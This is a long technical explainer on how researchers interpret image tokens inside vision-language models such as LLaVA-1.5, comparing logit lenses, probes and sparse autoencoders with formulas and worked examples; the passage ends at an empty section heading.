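# Interpreting image tokens inside vision-language models with lenses, probes and sparse dictionaries

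## What is an image token, and what would it mean to interpret one?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Many of these models join two networks that were first trained separately. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, and a large language model, originally trained only on text, receives those vectors where it would otherwise receive words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, one of the simplest models of this kind. In LLaVA, a small trained network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model takes as input.

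An image token is the vector at one image position inside the language model, from the projector's output through every later layer. Interpreting it means finding out what information about the picture it holds and, if possible, putting that into words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the language model accounts for more than 95 percent of the parameters in a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B. Explaining how such a model gets from a picture to an answer therefore requires looking at these vectors.

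### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, which was released earlier that year. Suppose a user gives the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a dog on a sofa and asks what colour the dog is.

The software first converts the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. The vision encoder, CLIP-ViT-L-336px, divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Its image encoder has 24 layers, and in each layer every patch can exchange information with every other patch. LLaVA-1.5 takes the output of the second-to-last layer, according to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, and discards one extra vector that CLIP keeps for the whole image. This leaves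 a 576 × 1024 matrix with one row per patch.

The projector comes next. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two linear layers and a nonlinear function between them. It processes each row separately, so no information passes between patches at this step. Its output is a 576 × 4096 matrix, because 4096 is the width of the language model, Vicuna-7B. It is trained on image-and-answer pairs, with no word labels for individual patches.

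A tokenizer splits the question into word pieces, each with an index in a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up the matching row of its input embedding matrix. The configuration file *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json* lists a vocabulary of 32,064 entries, so this matrix is 32,064 × 4096. The standard LLaVA-1.5 prompt contains, in order, a marker for the user's turn, the image, the question, and a marker for the assistant's turn. The raw prompt has a placeholder index where the image goes, and the software replaces it with the 576 projected vectors. If all the text, including the markers, comes to M tokens, the language model receives a (576 + M) × 4096 matrix.

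From here on the language model applies the same operations to image positions as to word positions. It has 32 layers, and the vector that it holds at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Each layer adds something to the hidden state and leaves the rest in place. In the notation of Neo and colleagues, for position *i* and layer *l*:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

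Here *a* is the output of the attention sublayer and *f* the output of the feed-forward sublayer. The feed-forward sublayer works on one position at a time. Attention is the only place where information moves from one position to another:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The matrices Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are learned linear functions of the hidden states, and d_k is the dimension of each query vector. Comparing a position's query with each key gives a set of scores. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. M here is the causal mask, not the number of text tokens. In row *i*, its entries are 0 for position *i* and earlier positions, and −∞ for later ones. A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so each position receives information only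 from itself and earlier positions.

To produce a word, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position, rescales it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has the shape 4096 × 32,064. This gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model appends the chosen word piece and repeats the procedure. In LLaVA-1.5 the unembedding matrix and the input embedding matrix have separate weights, which matters because some tools compare image tokens with one and some with the other.

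Each image position has 33 vectors, counting the projector's output as layer 0. For one photograph, a researcher therefore has 576 × 33 = 19,008 vectors of 4096 numbers each to explain.

### An image token cannot depend on a question that comes after it

At layer 0, the image tokens depend only on the picture. At every later layer, the causal mask lets an image position draw only on itself and earlier positions, which hold other patches and any fixed text that opens the prompt. If the question comes after the image, it therefore cannot affect the image positions at any layer. All 19,008 vectors are the same whether the question is about the dog's colour or the make of the sofa. The model has to select the information relevant to the question at the text positions that follow the image.

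This depends on the order of the prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA, they placed the first question before or after the image at random. The order also affects how the model produces its answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) cut the direct attention link from the answer position to the question tokens at every layer. Accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532 when the question came last but did not change when it came first, and the paper concludes that in the question-first case the answer position draws on the image instead. That would fit with image tokens having absorbed some of the question's content, but the cut alone cannot prove it, because other tokens between the question and the answer can also relay that content. Either way, results on image tokens from question-first and question-last prompts are not directly comparable.

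The mask also gives patches unequal context. Assuming the usual order, row by row from the top left, the first patch can attend to no other patch inside the language model, while the last can attend to all 575 others. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) argues that this conflicts with the vision encoder, which lets every patch attend to every other. This matters for interpretation because two patches of the same blue sky, one at the top of the picture and one at the bottom, may end up with different hidden states just because the lower one can attend to more patches.

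### Why there is no correct label

Interpreting the hidden state of a word is hard, but the researcher can check an interpretation against two known words. One is the word at that position, whose index selected a row of the embedding matrix. The other is the next word, which training pushed the final hidden state towards predicting. For example, if a tool reports "dog" at the position of "dog", or "barked" at the position just before "barked", the report matches one of these words.

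An image token has neither a corresponding input word nor a target word to predict. The projector can output any point in a 4096-dimensional space, and nothing forces that point to coincide with the embedding of a word. Neo and colleagues class image tokens as soft prompts, which are input vectors that steer a language model without standing for any vocabulary item. They add that image tokens typically have much higher norms (lengths) than text tokens. LLaVA's training loss covers only the words of the answer, so the model is never trained to predict a particular word at any image position.

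The last hidden state at an image position has no effect on the answer. In layer 32, the final layer, the answer position gathers information from the image tokens as they stood after layer 31, and no later layer uses layer 32's update to them. A word that a tool finds in that last state may well describe the picture, but it is a by-product of weights that serve other positions.

The content of an image patch doesn't give its token a single correct label. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels on the chest of a man in a red sweater could count as "man", "sweater", "red" or "wool". The token may also hold information about the rest of the scene, because CLIP mixes information between patches before the language model receives them. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the missing label, and each substitute involves a decision about what counts as success. Neo and colleagues used human annotations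 of objects, and counted a position as correct when the decoded word matched the class of the object there. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, asked GPT-5 whether any of five candidate words fitted the marked region, and accepted words that were only conceptually related to it or that named something elsewhere in the image. On 1,020 cases that the researchers also judged by hand, GPT-5 agreed with them with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That agreement is respectable, but the two studies' criteria differ so much that their percentages are hardly comparable.

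### Lenses, probes and sparse dictionaries

A lens takes one hidden state and returns a ranked list of words or phrases. Krojer and colleagues describe the common recipe, which is to compare the hidden state with a bank of reference vectors, each with a description attached, and return the descriptions of the most similar vectors. The logit lens uses the columns of the unembedding matrix as its bank and the inner product as its similarity, so it treats an intermediate hidden state as though it were the final one. The embedding lens uses the rows of the input embedding matrix and cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length. LatentLens also uses cosine similarity, but its bank consists of hidden states that the language model produced for words in real sentences. None of these lenses needs training, and all of them return descriptions for any vector, including random noise.

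A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a known property from a hidden state, such as whether the patch lies on an animal. The researcher trains it on many labelled hidden states and measures its accuracy on others that were not used in training. Probes can detect information that no single word expresses, such as position or depth, but only if the researcher chooses to test for it and has the labels. High accuracy does not show whether the language model uses the information. Krojer and colleagues note that the logit lens and the embedding lens are in effect linear probes whose weights are taken from the model rather than trained separately.

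Sparse dictionaries work by taking the vector apart. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few entries of a very large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 language models, and they define the two halves as follows. For a hidden state **x** with *n* numbers, the encoder computes

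$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The vector *f*(*x*) has *M* entries, with *M* much larger than *n*. In Gemma Scope it runs from about 16,000 to about a million. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Other designs use an ordinary ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the entries, or keep only the K largest. Each column of *W_dec* is a direction in the hidden space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the few columns whose entries survived, plus a constant. Such a dictionary entry with its direction is a feature. (Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latent", to keep it apart from whatever concepts the language model really has.)

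Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The squared distance measures reconstruction error. The L0 term counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one, so a higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. No term in this loss depends on what a feature means, so researchers attach labels afterwards, usually by looking at the text on which a feature is active.

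For a given hidden state, an SAE returns a short list of active features with their strengths, and a remainder, *x* − *x̂*, that the dictionary failed to express. Researchers usually summarize the remainder with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average hidden state. An FVU of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and one means the SAE did no better than that guess. Lenses provide no comparable measure of how much of a hidden state they miss.

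Gemma Scope's main dictionaries were trained only on hidden states from text, with between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each SAE. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tried them on images by connecting a CLIP encoder to a Gemma 2 model through a linear projector. It kept both networks frozen, so the language model stayed essentially the one the dictionaries were made for. The feature labels in such an experiment describe text, and whether they also describe image patches has to be tested.

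### Three meanings of "text-like"

Papers in this field often report that image tokens are, or become, text-like. The phrase covers at least three claims.

- **Decodable through the output vocabulary**: the unembedding matrix gives its top scores to words that describe the image content.
- **Close to hidden states of text**: the nearest neighbours of the image token, among stored hidden states of words in sentences, are words that describe the image content.
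- **Reconstructible by a text-trained dictionary**: an SAE that learned only from text rebuilds the image token with a small reconstruction error.

An image token can be text-like, in that its vector is close to those of text, even when the output vocabulary fails to give the content of its patch. Krojer and colleagues gave a picture of printed words to a combination of CLIP and the language model OLMo-7B. At the image position where "couch" was printed, the nearest hidden states of text belonged to the word "couch", but the logit lens returned "potato". Both results make sense, because the unembedding matrix is used to predict the next word, and "potato" often follows "couch".

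A dictionary trained on text can reconstruct an image token poorly even when the logit lens and the nearest text state both give a sensible word. Suppose, in three dimensions, that all hidden states of text lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, with "dog" along the first and "cat" along the second, and that the unembedding directions for the two words lie along the same axes. For an image token at (3, 0, 4), the logit lens gives "dog" a score of 3 and "cat" a score of 0. The nearest text state is also "dog", with a cosine similarity of 0.6. But the dictionary has no direction outside the plane, so the best reconstruction it can return is (3, 0, 0), which loses 16 of the 25 units of squared length, or 64 percent.

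## What does the projector do to image features?

In the three-dimensional example, the image token had a component that no text state shared. Whether real image tokens have such components depends first on the projector, whose training sets no target for the image tokens themselves.

### The caption loss

One training step starts with an image, an instruction and a caption. The projector maps each encoder vector $v_i$ to an image token $p_i = g_\theta(v_i)$, where θ stands for the projector's weights, and the image tokens precede the instruction and the caption. For each caption token, the language model computes a probability from everything before it. Krojer and colleagues write the loss as

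$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\sum_{t=T_{instr}+1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{img})$$

The first $T_{instr}$ text tokens are the instruction, so the sum runs over caption tokens only. Backpropagation through every layer of the language model then computes how a small change in each image token would change the loss, and from that how to adjust θ. In the simplest setup, the weights of the vision encoder and the language model are frozen, so training changes only θ.

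An image token influences the caption only through its keys and values, which later positions use in attention. Image tokens can therefore work without resembling word embeddings, as long as they lead those positions to the right words. The projector's outputs may still end up close to word embeddings, because a frozen language model already handles the embedding of "dog" well and may respond usefully to a vector near it.

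The projector can in principle keep all the information in the image features. A matrix that maps 1024 numbers to 4096 can be reversible, with outputs that fill a 1024-dimensional subspace of the larger space. An MLP can bend that subspace but cannot add dimensions to it. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) classes LLaVA's MLP as "feature-preserving" because it keeps one vector per patch, and classes projectors that output a shorter sequence as "feature-compressing". These labels refer to the number of vectors, and the paper estimates information loss for both kinds. Even a reversible map can shrink some differences between patches until they are too small for the language model to use.

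### A single matrix is enough for captions

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested how simple a projector can be. They froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, and trained one matrix between the two on the caption loss. They called the method LiMBeR and trained the matrix for 15,000 steps on Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of captioned images.

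The researchers compared three encoders trained with different amounts of language. CLIP learned from full captions, the image classifier NFRN50 learned from category names, and BEIT learned without any language, by filling in hidden parts of images. For comparison, they also trained their own copy of an earlier system, MAGMA, which uses the same CLIP encoder but tunes it and adds trained layers to the language model.

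| Setup | Image tokens | COCO captions (CIDEr-D) | Visual questions, 4 examples given (%) | Caption names the right animal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, matrix only | 144 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 59 |
| NFRN50, matrix only | 2 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEIT, matrix only | 196 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 13 |
| NFRN50 with random weights, matrix only | 2 | 4.8 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| MAGMA, encoder and language model also tuned | 144 | 47.5 | 41.5 | – |
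| No image | – | – | 37.0 | – |

CIDEr-D measures how well a caption agrees with captions written by people, giving more weight to informative words. On this measure the single matrix with CLIP did better than MAGMA, so captioning did not depend on tuning either network. The matrix helped much less with question answering. GPT-J scored 37.0 percent without any image and only about three points higher with CLIP. With BEIT, it scored lower than it did without an image.

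The number of image tokens differs between encoders, which complicates the comparison between CLIP and NFRN50. Comparing BEIT before and after fine-tuning on image classification avoids this problem, because the architecture and number of image tokens stay the same. Its COCO score rose from 22.3 to 51.0 after fine-tuning, so training on category names evidently made its features much easier for the language model to use.

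Merullo and colleagues also argue that BEIT transfers coarse visual properties even when GPT-J names the wrong animal. Their measure of taxonomic similarity gives this little support, because the wrong animals had an average similarity of 0.80 to the right ones, while animals picked at random reached 0.76. Stronger support comes from comparing the properties of the animals in the captions, such as stripes or claws, with those of the animals in the pictures. BEIT reached an average precision of 0.89, against 0.71 for random picks.

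Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and vision models learn structurally similar spaces. I think the experiment supports a weaker claim. The matrix for CLIP has 3072 × 4096 weights, or about 12.6 million, so it can rotate, stretch and discard directions as training requires, and GPT-J's own layers then process the result further. The researchers also compared the spaces without any trained map, by checking whether animals with similar image vectors had similar caption vectors in GPT-J. The correlation was very low for every encoder. LiMBeR does show that a linear map can put the encoder's information into a form that GPT-J can use. But it may overstate how much information arrives, because a language model that recognises a beach can add a sandcastle by guesswork, a problem that the researchers themselves raise.

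LiMBeR is often cited on whether the projector's outputs mean anything as words. In it, Merullo and colleagues state that these vectors do not correspond to discrete language tokens, but they report no experiment that decodes them. Neo and colleagues cite LiMBeR and a paper on soft prompts for the claim that projector outputs have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. This claim is stronger than the one in LiMBeR and needs its own evidence.

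Some evidence suggests that much of the translation happens inside the language model. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) summarises work by Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), who joined a frozen language model to a self-supervised image encoder with a linear projector. They found neurons in deeper layers that respond to particular visual concepts and causally affect the caption, but no direct conversion of visual information into text in the early layers. *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion about specialised image domains. When researchers fine-tune only the projector, it adapts so that the language model can apply knowledge it already has, but the projector does not itself extract the attributes that matter in the domain.

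### How far the comparison with soft prompts goes

In prompt tuning, a researcher places trainable vectors, called soft prompts, before the text and adjusts them directly until the frozen language model performs a task well. According to Krojer and colleagues, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) found that the words nearest to these vectors were sometimes interpretable, but generic and only broadly related to the task. Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, dispute the view that soft prompts are word-like units.

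Image tokens and soft prompts are both shaped by a loss on text positions only. Prompt tuning sets each vector freely and uses the same vectors for every input, whereas a projector is one function that has to serve every patch of every training image. LLaVA-1.5's projector has about 21 million weights for hundreds of thousands of images, so training cannot choose each image token separately, and patches with nearly identical features get nearly identical tokens. This is a reason to expect image tokens to be more regular than soft prompts, so evidence that soft prompts are not word-like doesn't show that image tokens aren't either.

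### Which training choices matter

Krojer and colleagues varied one model's training to see how its image tokens changed. The baseline joins CLIP to the language model OLMo-7B through a three-layer MLP, with both networks frozen. It was trained on captions averaging 167 words. GPT-5 judged 72.3 percent of its image tokens interpretable under LatentLens, averaged across layers. For each variant, the researchers measured the change in this percentage and how many of the five nearest words at each patch matched the baseline's.

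| Change to the baseline | Interpretable image tokens (percentage points) | Shared nearest words, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Linear map instead of MLP | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| First sentence of each caption only | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model not frozen | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Spatial task, language model frozen | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Spatial task, language model not frozen | −30.2 | 0.0 |

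The seed sets the projector's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing it left the percentage almost the same but replaced half of the nearest words, usually with closely related ones. The caption loss allows this because several different arrangements of image tokens produce good captions. This result is also the standard for judging the other rows. The linear map shares 2.1 nearest words with the baseline, close to the 2.5 that the baseline shares with a copy of itself trained with a different seed.

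Image tokens can therefore resemble text without a nonlinear projector or long captions. The differences of a few points are probably not worth interpreting, because when the researchers retrained the baseline, the percentage fell from 75.1 halfway through training to 71.3 at the end.

The training task made a large difference. In the spatial task, the model had to say whether an object was at the "top" or "bottom". About 40 percent of image tokens still counted as interpretable, but their neighbours were the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Lester and colleagues found similarly generic task words near soft prompts. Because the training task can determine whether the same encoder and language model give image tokens that resemble descriptions of the picture, a shared structure between the two networks cannot be the whole explanation. Krojer and colleagues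 conclude that the language-based task of captioning is necessary. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a choice between two answers also gives the projector far less information per example than a caption does. A task with many possible answers but no descriptive sentences would separate the two explanations.

The saved copies also show when the resemblance appears. GPT-5 judged 11.7 percent of image tokens interpretable after 100 training steps, or about 800 examples. After 1,000 steps, the figure was 67 percent in the first two layers examined but 17 percent in the deeper ones. By step 6,000, all the examined layers had reached about 75 percent.

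In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) similarly tracked the outputs of a LLaVA-style MLP, comparing them with word embeddings by cosine similarity after 100, 1,000 and 2,000 steps and after the final fine-tuning. For a picture of apples, the nearest words changed from "Arts" to "Green Apple" and from "numerous" to "five". They take this as evidence that the MLP gradually moves image features towards the embeddings of related words. However, they illustrate only a couple of scenes and don't count how often the nearest words fit. In Krojer and colleagues' broader comparison, how often they fit depended heavily on the language model.

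### Image tokens are much longer than text tokens

Krojer and colleagues trained nine combinations of encoder and language model, and in all of them image tokens had larger norms than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The largest image-token norms were around 1,000 with OLMo-7B, while some exceeded 100,000 with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Among the encoders, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, gave the largest norms.

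The large norms come from the whole vector and not from a few extreme coordinates, which would also distort cosine similarities. Krojer and colleagues checked this by looking at the individual values in the image token with the largest norm in each model. The values followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of about 10 to 20 for OLMo and about 1,700 to 11,000 for the other two language models.

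Image tokens can be this long because language models of this type rescale a hidden state to a standard size before each sublayer processes it. If the projector made an image token ten times longer, the first attention sublayer would receive the same input. But each sublayer's output is added to the hidden state at its full length, so a long image token keeps its direction through many layers. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 10 at a right angle to an image token. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.71 if the token has length 10, and 0.995 if it has length 100.

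This fits another of Krojer and colleagues' measurements. With frozen language models, image tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their own layer-0 vectors through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Krojer and colleagues explain that the encoder has already mixed context into the image tokens, so the language model has less to add. The length of the image token vectors may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. Scaling these vectors down before the first layer would test this.

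A vector's length does not affect cosine similarity or change which word the logit lens ranks first. It matters more for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text, because the SAE's thresholds were set on much shorter vectors. If it receives a vector a hundred times longer, it may activate many features because of the length alone. Reconstruction error on image tokens is hard to interpret unless the researcher says how the vectors were scaled.

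### They also point in different directions

Even when vector length is ignored, image tokens are not especially close to text. Researchers call the separation between image and text vectors in a shared space the modality gap. At layer 16, Krojer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each image token and its nearest stored text state. For CLIP with LLaMA3 or Qwen2, the similarities formed two clusters, at about 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4.

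A cosine similarity of 0.4 means that only 16 percent of the image token's squared length lies along the direction of its nearest text state. This is still well above chance if we assume that text states point in random directions, since the best match among a few million of them in 4096 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.08. Real hidden states are not spread so evenly, so the true chance level is probably higher. Still, the comparison shows how an image token can have a sensible nearest word while most of its squared length lies in other directions.

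Krojer and colleagues suggest that one cluster could correspond to salient content and the other to background. They did not test this, and the clusters mostly merged into one when SigLIP was the encoder.

Some differences between image tokens come from the encoder and have little to do with the patch. Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that vision transformers, including a version of CLIP, give a few background patches unusually high norms and seem to store information about the whole image there. They call these register tokens. Neo and colleagues looked for them in the output of LLaVA-1.5's projector. They selected image tokens whose norms were more than two standard deviations from the mean and found about three per image. If a lens decodes one of these tokens as "beach", the word may describe the whole photograph rather than the patch.

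Neo and colleagues replaced the register tokens with an average image token. In about 5 percent of cases, LLaVA-1.5 then failed to mention an object it had previously named. None of its yes-or-no answers about objects changed. Register tokens therefore matter little for finding a small object, the task tested here, but they might matter more for questions about the scene as a whole.

### Why some studies freeze the language model

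LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, and the second trains the language model as well. In the second stage, the projector adapts to a language model that is also changing, so a dictionary or stored text states taken from the original language model may no longer fit. Krojer and colleagues therefore collected new text states from the fine-tuned language model in Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct.

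*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* freezes the language model, so training on images can't change its features. If a text feature responds to an image token, the model must therefore have had that feature before it received any images.

However, frozen models are weaker and may behave differently from fully trained ones. On a ten-point scale of caption quality, Krojer and colleagues' nine frozen combinations averaged 6.0, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. Image tokens also change far more inside Qwen2-VL, where their cosine similarity to the layer-0 vector falls from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers. Qwen2-VL also differs in its data and image preprocessing, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause. Still, a frozen model may be a poor guide to how much the later layers change image tokens in a fully trained one.

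Fine-tuning the language model doesn't necessarily make image tokens less text-like. In the ablation above, unfreezing it raised the share of interpretable tokens by 5.5 points. Some of that gain may be noise, but there is no sign of a drop. The reason to freeze the model is to keep the reference vectors fixed.

### Projectors that output mixtures of words

Another approach is to build the resemblance to text into the projector. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, argue that an ordinary MLP often gives the language model noisy inputs unlike anything it saw in training. Their projector, ALIGN, first assigns a weight to every word piece in the vocabulary and then averages the word embeddings with those weights. For one patch with features *v*:

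$$w = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_2\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_1 v))\big), \qquad p = \sum_{k=1}^{V} w_k\, e_k$$

$W_1$ maps the features to the language model's width, $W_2$ gives one score per vocabulary item, and $e_k$ is the embedding of item *k*. Training starts with $W_2$ equal to the language model's unembedding matrix, so the initial weights come from something close to a logit-lens reading of the projected patch.

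The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one, so the image token lies in the convex hull of the word embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages. An average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so the very large norms of the MLP models cannot occur at layer 0.

The projector's output is restricted only because the weights must be positive and sum to one. With arbitrary weights, combinations of word embeddings could normally produce every vector in the space, because there are far more embeddings than dimensions. Liao and colleagues describe the weights in LangBridge, a similar projector, as a probability distribution, but their written formula has no softmax. Whether LangBridge keeps image tokens inside the convex hull therefore depends on a step that the formula leaves out.

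Masry and colleagues tested ALIGN on nine document-reading benchmarks and report that it outperformed other projectors under the same training configuration. They also compared complete models after the same instruction tuning. Their version with Llama 3.1-8B averaged 62.9, against 60.3 for the larger Llama 3.2-11B vision model and 57.6 for DocOwl1.5-8B. It beat the Llama 3.2-11B model on six benchmarks and lost on three. Because the complete models differ in much more than the projector, these scores show that a model can perform well with ALIGN's constraint, but not how much the constraint contributes. Documents may also suit the constraint unusually well, because many of their patches contain printed words.

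The constraint adds many parameters. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 items, $W_2$ alone has roughly 525 million, about 25 times as many as LLaVA-1.5's whole projector. Liao and colleagues reduce this number by using only 19,200 frequent word pieces that the LLaMA and Qwen vocabularies share. Because the projector outputs weights over words, a researcher can also train it with one language model and then apply those word weights to the embeddings of another. They report that a projector trained with Qwen2-0.5B worked with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with almost no loss of performance. This suggests that the word weights carry some meaning independent of any one language model, but it doesn't prove it, because the new combination still goes through instruction tuning, which can repair a poor fit.

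This design is attractive for interpretation because every image token comes with a list of words and weights. The list describes exactly how the projector built the vector, but it may not be readable. The formula allows the weight to be spread over thousands of words, and the resulting average can lie inside the convex hull of the embeddings without being close to any of them. Masry and colleagues also train the full model in the first two of their three stages, so the embeddings can shift while the projector learns to combine them. The list holds only at layer 0, because the language model's first layer adds an update that can take the vector outside the hull.

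## What does the logit lens show at image positions?

After the projector produces an image token, each layer of the language model adds something to it. The logit lens is the easiest way to follow those changes, because it reuses weights the model already uses to predict the next word. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for text-only models.

### From a hidden state to a word

For the hidden state at position *i* after layer *l*, the lens computes

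$$z = W_U^{T}\,N(h_i^{l}), \qquad N(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and *z* holds a score for each vocabulary item. A softmax can turn these scores into probabilities. *N* is the final normalisation, which LLaVA's language model applies just before the unembedding matrix. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its *d* coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, *g*. (In practice, a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero.) Neo and colleagues leave *N* out of their written formula, but it can affect the result.

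Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "dog", "sofa" and "the", and hidden states have three coordinates. Let each word's unembedding vector be one axis, so that the coordinates score "dog", "sofa" and "the" in that order. Suppose an image token has the hidden state (7, 1, 5). Its mean square is 75/3 = 25, so the normalisation divides by 5. With all gains equal to 1, the scores are 1.4, 0.2 and 1.0. The softmax gives "dog" 51 percent, "sofa" 15 percent and "the" 34 percent, so the lens returns "dog".

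Without the division, the scores would be 7, 1 and 5, and "dog" would have a probability of 88 percent. The division therefore changes the probabilities but not the ranking, while the gains can change both. If the third gain were 2, for example, the word "the" would score 2.0 and rank first.

For one photograph, LLaVA-1.5-7B has 19,008 vectors at image positions, and the lens scores each one against 32,064 vocabulary items, which gives about 609 million scores. Researchers usually keep only the top word at each position, or they pick one word, such as "dog", and plot its probability across the patches as a heat map.

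### Why it was a surprise that this works

A text-only model is trained to predict the next word from the final-layer hidden state at every position, and the states a few layers earlier often encode a similar prediction. Neo and colleagues would therefore expect the lens to work on text. They had no such reason to expect it to work at image positions, because LLaVA isn't trained to predict the next word there.

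Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, work out how little training signal reaches an image token. At the final layer *L*, the gradient of the loss with respect to an image state is exactly zero. One layer earlier, an image state can affect the answer only through the attention in the last layer, which gives the bound

$$\big\|\nabla_{h_{L-1}(s)}\mathcal{L}\big\| \;\le\; C\sum_{j} a_{js}\,\big\|\nabla_{h_L(j)}\mathcal{L}\big\|$$

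Here *s* is an image position, *j* runs over the answer positions, $a_{js}$ is the attention weight from *j* to *s* in the last layer, and *C* is a constant. If the answer positions give a patch little weight, its state at that layer receives almost no signal.

However, the bound applies to individual vectors, while training changes the weights, which image and text positions share. Most of what those weights do comes from pretraining on text. An image token that resembles a hidden state from a sentence about dogs may move towards dog-related vocabulary because the model's layers do that to any such vector. Neo and colleagues suggest something similar. They cite the hypothesis of Geva and colleagues (2022) that language models build predictions by promoting concepts in vocabulary space, and propose that it may extend to vision-language models. If this explanation is right, the lens should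 also return likely next words instead of descriptions at some image positions.

### How often the right word comes out

Several groups applied the lens to vision-language models in 2024, including Shukor and Cord, and Jiang and colleagues, who used it to reduce hallucinations. Neo and colleagues measured how often it returns the right word, using 170 validation images from COCO, a dataset of photographs with labelled objects. Each image had an object of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels. They decoded the patches on the object at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and counted how many gave the object's class name as the top word. For each image, they then used the layer where the largest share of these patches did so.

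At the best layer, an average of 23.7 percent of object patches gave the correct class word. The best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, a total that presumably includes the projector's output as well as the 32 layers. With Qwen2-VL-2B and 253 images, the share was 6.5 percent, and the best layer was on average 25.1 out of 29.

A random vocabulary item would almost never match, so 23.7 percent is clearly not luck. But the count covers only patches on the object, so it can't show how well the word distinguishes the object from its surroundings. A lens that returned "dog" at every position of any picture containing a dog would score 100 percent.

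The exact-word criterion also makes the lens look worse than it is. At positions showing a man in a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found "swe", "diam" and "cross", which they read as the sweater and its diamond and cross patterns. At positions showing a child in a go-kart, they found "look" and "gaz" where they might have expected "face". None of the tokens they found would count as a match for "person". Some COCO class names, such as "traffic light", don't fit in a single vocabulary item.

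Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises the average match rate. If 30 percent of object patches match at layer 24 and 10 percent at layer 28 in one image, and the percentages are reversed in another, the average at the best layer is 30 percent, but either layer alone averages only 20 percent. The average best layer would be 26, where neither image peaked. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the effect on the real figure may be modest, but 23.7 percent is still an upper estimate of what any single layer gives.

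The average layer also hides differences between objects. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the lens to five randomly chosen image tokens on each of three objects. The tokens on a plate were uninformative until the middle layers, where they decoded to "plate", "white" and "round". For a hat and a bowl, the object's name was the top prediction in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" followed later. Three objects are too few to establish which pattern is typical, but they show that some image tokens are readable before the average layer of 25.7.

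### What the Qwen2-VL result means

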